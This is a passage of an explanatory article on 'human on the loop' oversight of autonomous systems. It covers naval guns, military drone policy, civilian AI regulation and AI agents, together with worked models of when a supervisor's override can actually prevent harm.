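# Human on the loop: AI systems that act alone while a person can override them

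## What does it mean for a human to be on the loop?

A human is on the loop when a machine selects and carries out actions without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can override it by stopping, changing or reversing what it is doing. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person approves or chooses the action, and out of the loop when nobody monitors the machine closely enough to change what it does while it acts. Military planners and aerospace engineers use all three terms, and people now also apply them to cars and AI software. The person who can override the machine, generally called the supervisor, may be a sailor, a pilot, a driver or an office worker.

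The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles, can work in more than one of these ways. In automatic mode, its computer searches for targets, determines whether each is a threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. A sailor can break off the engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, the computer still finds and evaluates targets, but it then displays "recommend fire" and a sailor must fire the gun. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of the U.S. Navy training course *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), describes both modes and says that a ship engages an anti-ship missile less than a minute after first detecting it. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, writes that the purpose of such guns is to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

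### The loop and the person's place in it

The loop is a control cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which feeds into the next round. In the Phalanx, the radar detects an object and the computer determines whether it is a threat. If so, the gun fires, and the radar checks whether the object is still flying. Armed forces use a similar cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), to describe human decisions in combat.

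In manual mode, a sailor must act before a ship's gun fires, so the sailor is in the loop. In automatic mode, a sailor who watches the display with a hand near the override is on the loop. If the sailor walks away, or looks at something else at the critical moment, the human is out of the loop, even though the gun's mode, program and override haven't changed. The difference between on and out of the loop therefore depends on the person as much as on the machine, and can't be determined from a ship's equipment list.

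According to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, whether a human should be in, on or out of the loop depends largely on the pace of decisions and the communications available. Having a human in the loop to approve each action suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Having a human on the loop as a supervisor suits work in which human decisions may come too slowly and not every decision needs approval. Leaving the human out may be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "on the loop" similarly, for people who act mainly as supervisors and intervene only when necessary.

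People often have different loops in mind, so a claim about a person's position means little unless it names the action in question. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence teams, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the loop means the launch, but not if it means the missile's guidance. The Phalanx has the same ambiguity, because a person chose to switch it to automatic, even if no person is involved in the later bursts.

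### What happens when the person does nothing

For a given action, the first two positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The system doesn't act if the person is in the loop, but it goes ahead if the person is on the loop.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, included both rules in a five-level scale for weapons, which he adapted from older research in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At the third level, a program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program selects a target and the human has "restricted time to veto". The two weapons could have nearly identical hardware. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that talk of loops obscures what people actually do when they work with machines, but they too want designers to ask whether a machine acts unless someone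 stops it or only when someone tells it to.

Things have gone wrong for ships with the Phalanx under both rules. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that his crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. A lookout saw the missile with only seconds left, and the crew were still switching the gun to automatic when it struck. An unnamed official said in the same newspaper's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that in manual mode the gun would not have fired but should have given alarms.

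Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Investigators suspected that the gun was not fully working. In the timeline of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun in "standby mode" about a minute before the first hit, which does not quite match the captain's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Stark never turned to a position from which the gun could fire. Still, Brindel had a sensible reason for choosing manual mode, and what he was worried about happened in the next war.

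On 25 February 1991 the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi targets ashore when the crew of a British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was already in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, spraying the Missouri with 20 mm rounds, as TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts. The gun didn't need anyone's approval to fire, so to prevent the burst a sailor on the Jarrett would have had to recognise the mistake and intervene first.

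The blocking rule is safe when inaction does little harm, but not when a missile is seconds away from a ship. If the person is slow, absent or confused, the blocking rule can stop a necessary action, while the other rule can let a wrong one go ahead.

A supervisor's silence is also poor evidence of consent. The supervisor may have agreed with the proposed action, misunderstood it, or been busy with another alarm. A machine that acts unless vetoed will go ahead in all three cases.

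### Supervisory control and the ten-level scale

The arrangement existed before the phrase "human on the loop." In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied robot arms for undersea work, where human divers were reaching their limits in depth and skill. An operator could steer each movement of such an arm. Sheridan developed an alternative called supervisory control, in which the device has its own sensors and computer and makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. One manipulator at his university could run a stored routine for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, and the operator could interrupt it by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

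After a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) noted in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that engineers were already applying the idea to power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. In their definition, human operators set the initial conditions, monitor, adjust intermittently and receive information, while a computer itself closes the control loop. They admitted that designers were "neophytes" who were building such systems before they knew enough about them. The new role took people off the manual controls, but it still depended on their decisions and was vulnerable to errors in them.

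*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale of how much of a job to give the computer. Later writers on automation copied and adapted the scale many times.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ranges from carrying out the person's decision to proposing a single action; the person decides | No action |
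| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The action has already happened, perhaps unnoticed |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if the computer determines that the person should know | The same |
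| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer alone determines the outcome |

At level 6, the system acts if the person says nothing, whereas at level 5 it needs the person's approval. Level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. Level 7 is harder to classify because the person learns of an action only after it has happened and can override it only by reversing it. The person is therefore on the loop if the action can be undone, and out of the loop if it can't, as when a shell has been fired. The time allowed for a veto also matters. Sheridan and Verplank gave the person at level 6 plenty of time, whereas Sharkey describes a veto under time pressure.

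A single scale also doesn't show how much of the work the computer has done before the person gets involved. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In manual mode the Phalanx computer performs the first two and recommends the third, which leaves the sailor to accept the recommendation and fire. That sailor is in the loop by any definition, yet may have little evidence that the target is a threat except the computer's assessment.

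### The Air Force plan of 2009

The U.S. Air Force's plan for its drones, *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), uses the newer phrase "man on the loop" for the older idea of supervisory control. Its assumptions include the capability of "supervisory control ('man on the loop')". The planners expected people to be increasingly on the loop rather than in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

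They expected this mainly because of speed. They predicted that by 2047 technology would be able to cut a whole OODA loop to microseconds or nanoseconds, and that drones reacting at that pace would simply "perceive and act". No person can approve each step of a process that fast. The planners also saw a need to keep up with adversaries, who were seeking automation for their own drones.

They also expected one pilot to direct many aircraft at once. A pilot with enough aircraft can't approve every decision in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot needs twenty seconds to judge a request and that each aircraft makes one every two minutes. Six aircraft fill the pilot's whole time. With twelve, half the requests must wait, and the queue keeps growing. If the aircraft instead act unless vetoed, they no longer have to wait, but the pilot can still examine only half of their decisions, and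 the rest go ahead unexamined.

The U.S. Air Force planners insisted that humans would keep the ability to override the system, or change its level of autonomy, "instantaneously". This is hard to reconcile with the speeds they predicted. If a cycle takes one microsecond and a person needs one second to notice an error and respond, the machine completes a million cycles first. The person could still end an attack or recall an aircraft, but could not catch the bad decision that made it necessary. The planners also conceded that no communications link is 100 percent guaranteed. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval for an attack cannot attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed can continue, unless its designers have provided for the loss. Its supervisor is out of the loop until the link returns.

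The change of wording drew criticism within months. Moral Machines' *Path to Autonomy*, a blog post from August 2009, recalled Sharkey's warning that the human role in these decisions was becoming vanishingly small, and said that the move from "in" to "on" reinforced the trend. The planners had written that machines could be permitted to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders resolved legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes.

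### Cars and AI agents

Supervision by override is now used well beyond weapons. Some cars drive themselves for a time but require a driver to stay ready to take control. Like the sailor at the Phalanx, the driver can override the system, but must also respond when the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. After that signal, the driver can no longer let the car carry on as before by doing nothing.

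The newest setting is AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. The user can approve each step, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Interrupting the agent may prevent it from sending another email, but will not recall one that a recipient has already read.

Whether an override works on a gun, a car or an agent depends on the supervisor noticing the problem in time and the machine responding. If the override fails, there is also the question of who is responsible. When the Stark was attacked, its gun was in a mode that needed a person to fire it. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both careers ended. Responsibility is less clear when a gun in automatic mode hits a friendly ship, or when a car crashes seconds after signalling its driver to take the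 wheel.

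## How do rules and standards define the arrangement, and where do they disagree?

In most rules and standards, a system on the loop acts by itself under some kind of human supervision. They differ on what the supervisor must be able to do. The Pentagon expects an override that works before the damage becomes unacceptable. A group of experts advising the European Commission required only that people monitor the system and have a say in its design. The EU's AI Act doesn't use the phrase but lists abilities that a supervisor must have. In the United States, the definition helps determine which weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins.

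### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sets policy on weapons that act alone in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The 2023 version doesn't use the word "loop". It classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the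 loop and describes the operator-supervised category as closest to a human on the loop.

A pilot launches the AMRAAM missile, but it finds its own way to the target. Under these definitions, the Pentagon counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely the missile will find only the targets they chose. Steering, timing and even ranking the targets can all be automatic. The Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous because its computer selects the targets.

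The definition allows some damage before the override takes effect, but the Pentagon doesn't define "unacceptable" or set a minimum time for the operator to react. It says minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. When the Jarrett's gun hit the Missouri, a friendly battleship, in 1991, it had a manual override, but the rounds struck before anyone used it. Whether such a gun meets the definition depends on how much damage counts as unacceptable.

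It also depends on whether one judges the gun's design or what happened that day. The definition concerns design, and it requires that operators be able to intervene but not that one of them be watching at the time. Other parts of the directive partly make up for this. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and the services must certify that operators have been trained. No clause limits how many weapons one operator may supervise.

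### What the classification changes

Under the directive, a supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, and autonomous weapons normally need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. A similar panel must approve it before the armed forces field it. Among other things, the reviewers check that lawyers have examined the weapon and that it will stop or seek further instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

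Having an override doesn't by itself exempt a weapon from this review. The main exemption for supervised weapons covers only those that target equipment rather than people, and only when they defend against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. These weapons may protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The Phalanx fits this description. A gun with the same override would need the review if its owners meant it to search for targets ashore, and commanders may not switch an exempt weapon to such a use without approval.

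The exemption used to be narrower. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), it covered the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added uncrewed craft and "networked defense", in which the weapon can be some distance from the base or ship it protects. The supervisor of a distant weapon may need a radio link to stop it, unlike a sailor at a console on the same ship as the gun.

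The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for legislators, describes these categories differently. It equates the directive's autonomous weapons with a "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised weapons, whereas the directive expressly includes supervised weapons among autonomous ones. The primer's usage is natural, since few people would call a gun fully autonomous while a sailor stands ready to stop it.

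The difference could affect what Congress learns. According to the same briefing, the law requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Officials who counted as the Congressional Research Service does could leave supervised weapons out of the report, whereas the directive's definition would include them.

US policy doesn't require a human on the loop in every case. Under the directive's general rule, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule doesn't require manual control, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.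 A commander could exercise that judgment before launch and have no means of stopping the weapon afterwards. The policy doesn't prohibit such a weapon, though it would need the senior review.

A Senate committee has proposed stricter rules. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require systems to let human operators supervise them and to include a way to intervene or terminate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Designers would also have to provide fail-safes for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how the system selected its targets. Taken literally, this would rule out a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so its members may have intended a looser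 reading.

### When a weapon can do more than its users allow

A weapon may be able to act alone even when its users require a person to approve each attack. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once the drone identifies a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack. By that account, the drone is used with a person in the loop, although it can operate with a person on the loop.

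Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review only if they have no mode in which their makers or users intend them to work autonomously. An Altius drone that always waits for approval could therefore count as semi-autonomous, but adding a self-directed mode would make it autonomous. The two versions might differ by a software setting and a page of instructions. The review's coverage thus depends heavily on what officials say they intend, though the directive requires them to document any finding that a weapon is exempt.

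It can also be unclear whether a person selected the target. The directive allows an operator to select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the operator's approval of the attack no longer determines which tanks they will hit, so it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected the targets.

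### Why Human Rights Watch counts weak supervision as none

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted weapons into the usual three categories of in, on and out of the loop. It used the term "fully autonomous" for weapons out of the loop and also for weapons nominally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it.

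The reasoning is that an override protects the people in front of the weapon only if the operator has enough time and information to use it. Otherwise, those people are in as much danger as if there were no operator. Without the rule, a government could also comply with a ban on unsupervised weapons by seating someone at a screen with a stop button and half a second to press it.

Human Rights Watch didn't say how many seconds or how much information would make supervision adequate, just as the Pentagon hasn't said how much damage is unacceptable. A critic could add that under Human Rights Watch's approach, a weapon's category changes with circumstances. The same gun might have a human on the loop against a slow aircraft but out of the loop against a fast missile. Although this is awkward for a treaty, which needs categories that inspectors can check in advance, it describes the gun accurately.

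### Definitions for civilian AI

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's expert group on AI, uses the same phrase for something much weaker, a human who can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. It puts the ability to override a particular decision under a separate heading, "human-in-command", along with overseeing the system's overall activity and deciding when to use it. An engineer who helped design a lending system and reads monthly statistics about it could be on the loop in this sense without being able to stop a wrongful refusal.

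Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is closer to the military usage. Its "human over the loop" supervises the AI and can adjust its settings while it runs, or take control when it meets unexpected or undesirable events. The framework's example is satellite navigation, where the program plans the route and the driver can change it on the way to avoid congestion. However, the program only gives directions, and the driver steers the whole time. By the definitions used for weapons and agents, a driver who chooses whether to follow each instruction is in the loop.

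ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, grades systems by how much they do without outside control. The grade closest to a human on the loop is conditional automation, in which the system performs a task continuously while an external agent stands ready to take over. That agent need not be human, according to the standard's account of controllability. A program supervised by another program could therefore meet the definition even if no person could override either one.

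Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems accepts in its AI assessment catalogue that a person on the loop may correct the system's decisions afterwards. That is reasonable for a misfiled invoice, which someone can refile, but it would make little sense for a system that fires a gun, because a shot can't be undone.

In *Regulating Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2021), the policy researchers Firlej and Taeihagh compared American rules for weapons and for self-driving vehicles. They proposed setting aside the word "autonomy" and classifying human control as direct or indirect. This distinction helps explain the disagreement, because the sailor who breaks off an engagement has direct control over the gun, while the engineer in the European expert group's definition has at most an indirect influence, exercised long before the decision is made.

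### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its Article 14 on human oversight does not use terms such as "human on the loop". The article applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who receives public benefits. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

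The article then lists what supervisors must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because stopping some machines abruptly, such as a car in fast traffic, is dangerous.

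Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no general rule about what happens when the supervisor does nothing, so a system that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless stopped can both comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which puts them in the loop.

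The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The table compares the definitions on the points that matter most to someone who might have to use an override.

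| Definition | Must someone be watching? | Can they act before the harm? | Can they stop it or only correct it? | Who holds the override? | What if contact is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense (2023), supervised weapons | Not stated | Yes, before damage is "unacceptable" | Stop | The operator | No specific rule |
| Human Rights Watch | Yes | They must have a real chance to | Override | The operator | Not stated |
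| European expert group | Yes, by monitoring | Not required | Change the design | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore | Yes | Not stated | Take control or adjust settings | The human supervisor | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC 22989, conditional automation | An external agent must be ready | Not stated | Take over | A human or another agent | Not stated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to monitor it | This is an aim | Stop, override or reverse | The people given oversight | Not stated, but a stop must be safe |

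### Losing contact

The last column is the emptiest, although a lost connection is one of the most predictable ways for supervision to fail. Under the 2012 directive, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule, but its definitions partly replace it, because a weapon that its makers intend to choose new targets when the link drops is no longer semi-autonomous and would generally need the senior review.

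Neither version has a matching rule for supervised weapons. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and expects operators of a supervised weapon to be able to end an engagement even when the weapon fails. A strict reader could conclude from this that a remotely supervised weapon must have a second link or stop by itself if the first fails. A more lenient reader could conclude that the weapon may continue as long as it stays within the time and area its commander intended. The directive supports both readings, which lead to very different weapon designs.

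Weapons already in use reportedly differ in what they do without a link to an operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, could keep pursuing a target after losing the link, but a person had picked that target. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described, reportedly selects and attacks targets itself where radio control is impossible. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects this and has said that a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

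Jamming is also a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that they could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems might not. An armed force that buys a supervised weapon for this reason plans to use it where the supervisor is most likely to be unable to override it.

### The June 2026 memorandum

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, bears on who may hold an override. It orders national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they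 can grant waivers of up to a year.

The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many people see the contract rule as a response to that dispute, and the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

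There is a good argument for preventing vendors from shutting down a model on their own. Staff at an AI company can't see the battlefield, and a model that stops working during an operation could get people killed. A vendor's shutdown would also affect everyone using the model, not only the unit with the faulty weapon. But a company that supplies the same model to many customers may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in it, and under the memorandum it would have to persuade the government to act before it could switch the model off.

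The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is looser than the directive's because it doesn't mention ending an engagement, and corrective action could come after the damage. Some looseness is understandable, since the memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, and much of that AI does office work. But if the Pentagon used this wording in its rules for weapons, a supervised weapon might need only a supervisor who could fix the problem before the next attack.

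The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July 2026, with a deadline of 3 September, so the 2023 definitions may have changed since. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in such rewrites, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes, but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

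Just Security's analysis of the pending update to the directive recommended clarifying how narrow a "specific target group" must be and accounting for AI that plans operations rather than firing weapons. The directive's categories apply to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities. An AI that sorts intelligence and proposes targets may affect an attack more than the missile does, but it isn't clear which category, if any, covers it.

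### Is the phrase worth keeping?

With so many meanings in use, some critics consider the phrase itself a problem. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, published *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, an essay arguing that the term misleads. Wilson and colleagues make a similar argument in *Humanwashing*.

The definitions above support these critics. A lending system whose engineers only monitor it has a human on the loop under the European expert group's definition, but not under Singapore's, which requires that the person be able to take control. A company could choose whichever definition suited its product. Just Security warns that defence contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even at the expense of clarity for their users. The label can also understate human involvement. Anduril's "operator on the loop" suggested less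 of it than the company's chief executive described.

Dropping the phrase wouldn't solve this, because the alternatives are no more precise. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and Just Security finds "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. The loop terms at least convey whether the system waits for a person or acts alone, which legislators and the public need to know before they can debate anything else. The Just Security analysis favours refining the Pentagon's categories over replacing them, arguing that governments and companies need a shared vocabulary to reach lasting agreements.

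That defence works only if whoever uses the phrase also states the conditions. "The gun has a human on the loop" is too vague to be of much use. A more useful description is that the gun fires without approval, one sailor watches it and nothing else, she can stop it from the same ship but probably not before the first burst, and it stops firing if her console loses power. An inspector could check each of those claims, and a buyer could decide whether the first burst was an acceptable risk.

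## What must be true for an override to work?

An override prevents harm only if every step is finished before the harm happens. A sign of trouble must appear, the supervisor must notice it, work out what it means, decide what to do and act, and the machine must then stop. Even an alert, well-trained sailor close to the switch can't stop a gun before its first burst if these steps take longer than the gun takes to fire.

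### The time condition

The time window runs from the first sign that an action is wrong to the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any longer. An override can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to stop < time window.

Suppose a program starts deleting the wrong customer records at 50 a second, and the supervisor's screen shows this at once. She takes 15 seconds to notice the falling total, 12 to work out that these are live accounts, 5 to decide, and 6 to find and press the stop button. The program takes another 2 seconds to finish its last batch. By then, 40 seconds have passed and 2,000 records are lost. The window for preventing harm to any single record is practically zero because the deletion is itself the harm, so her override can only limit the damage. If the screen updates only every ten seconds,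 up to 500 more records may be lost before it shows the problem.

Now suppose that deleted records go into a bin that keeps them for 30 days. The supervisor is no faster, and 2,000 records still disappear from the accounts, but she has 30 days to restore each one. This works only if the bin is large enough and out of the program's reach. If it holds only 1,000 records and drops the oldest when full, it fills after 20 seconds, and 1,000 records are permanently lost by the time the program stops. A bin also doesn't prevent harm that happens while a record is missing, such as a pharmacist failing to see an allergy.

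Engineers who assess nuclear power plants apply nearly the same test to control-room crews. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures time from the start of the accident, so the analyst first subtracts the delay before any instrument shows a problem. The analyst then compares the remaining time with the time the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out the action, which can include walking to a valve, fetching tools and putting on protective clothing. If the crew needs more time than it has, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1, and the plant gets no credit for having a crew. The same applies if too few people are on shift or the crew can't reach the equipment.

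When a person would have too little time to act, the alternative is to automate the task. The nuclear standard ANS-58.8, as summarised by GlobalSpec, gives criteria for deciding whether an operator may start a safety system or the plant must start it automatically. But an NRC report on a two-loop reactor found that, in accidents such as a loss of coolant, the operator had more time than needed to act and still meet the safety criteria.

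The NRC guidance warns that people tend to underestimate how long a response will take, especially in complicated accidents, so analysts should ask about the slowest crews as well as the average. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) also warns that a single estimate can hide the risk from differences between crews. If half the crews need 30 seconds and half need 50, the average of 40 seconds fits within a 45-second window, but half the crews would still fail.

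The communications link to a remote supervisor adds a delay in each direction, so the supervisor sees a problem late and the command also arrives late. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff who answer its cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly four metres during the shorter round trip and seven during the longer one. It travels much farther while a person thinks, although the median doesn't show how slow the worst connections are. Waymo doesn't depend on these staff to avoid collisions, and the car can reject their advice.

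### The chance of success

Each step can also go wrong, and moderate failure rates at each one can combine to let most wrong actions through. Suppose the supervisor notices 80 percent of wrong actions, correctly judges 70 percent of those she notices, and acts in time on half of those she judges correctly. Her chance of stopping a wrong action is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so 72 percent of wrong actions get past her.

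The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method for estimating human error has the same structure. If a person fails to detect, understand, decide or execute, the whole action generally fails. The analyst calculates the overall probability of failure as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pc is the probability of such an error and Pt is the probability of running out of time. For this supervisor, Pc is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 and Pt is 0.5, so the probability of failure is again 0.72.

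Improving the weakest step helps most. A perfect alarm would raise the first figure from 0.8 to 1, but her overall chance would rise only to 0.35. Having enough time in every case would raise her overall chance to 0.56.

Adding a second supervisor with the same record would cut the failure rate from 72 percent to 52 percent only if the two people's failures were independent. Two people watching the same screen will tend to miss the same things, and they may also rely on each other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their oversight framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between them.

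### When the right to override raises total harm

A supervisor can also stop an action that was right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people overrode accurate outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. It also mentions people who override a system to feel needed.

Whether the right to override reduces harm overall depends on four things besides the supervisor's hit rate: how often the machine is wrong, how often she stops it when it is right, and what each kind of error costs. If *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions she stops, *f* the share of right actions she stops, *H* the harm from a wrong action and *C* the cost of a mistaken override, then overriding helps only if

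*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

Take the supervisor who stops 28 percent of wrong actions, and suppose that she also stops 1 percent of right ones. Over 10,000 actions, the results for three machines look like this:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped | Overriding raises total harm if a mistaken override costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 280 of 1,000 | 90 | 3.1 times the harm of a wrong action |
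| 1 in 100 | 28 of 100 | 99 | 28 percent of that harm |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 of 10 | 100 | 2.8 percent of that harm |

The supervisor is equally good in every row. As the machine improves, she has fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to stop a correct action by mistake, so an override that clearly helped on an early version can do more harm than good on a later one. If the machine errs once in a hundred actions, and a missed error does as much harm as a mistaken stop, adding her raises the total harm from 100 units to 171, with 72 from missed errors and 99 from mistaken stops.

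This supports making mistaken overrides less harmful more than it supports abolishing overrides. A mistaken pause may delay a deletion by only a minute, but in a ship's missile defence it can lead to the loss of the ship. Averages also hide rare disasters, so a supervisor who makes results slightly worse every day may still be worth keeping if she would catch the machine when it does something catastrophic.

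Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. If she requires less evidence, she stops more wrong actions but also more right ones. Better information or training can reduce both kinds of mistake, while a change in her willingness to step in reduces one kind and increases the other.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives thresholds for when the benefits of switching control between a person and a robot outweigh the downsides. If a person intervenes less than the lower threshold, the paper recommends alerting them or making the switch easier. A person who consistently intervenes more than the upper threshold may be intervening too much, and designers might look for ways to build trust in the robot. Building trust needs care, since the person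 may also intervene often because the robot is often wrong.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can handle with a formula for "fan-out":

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

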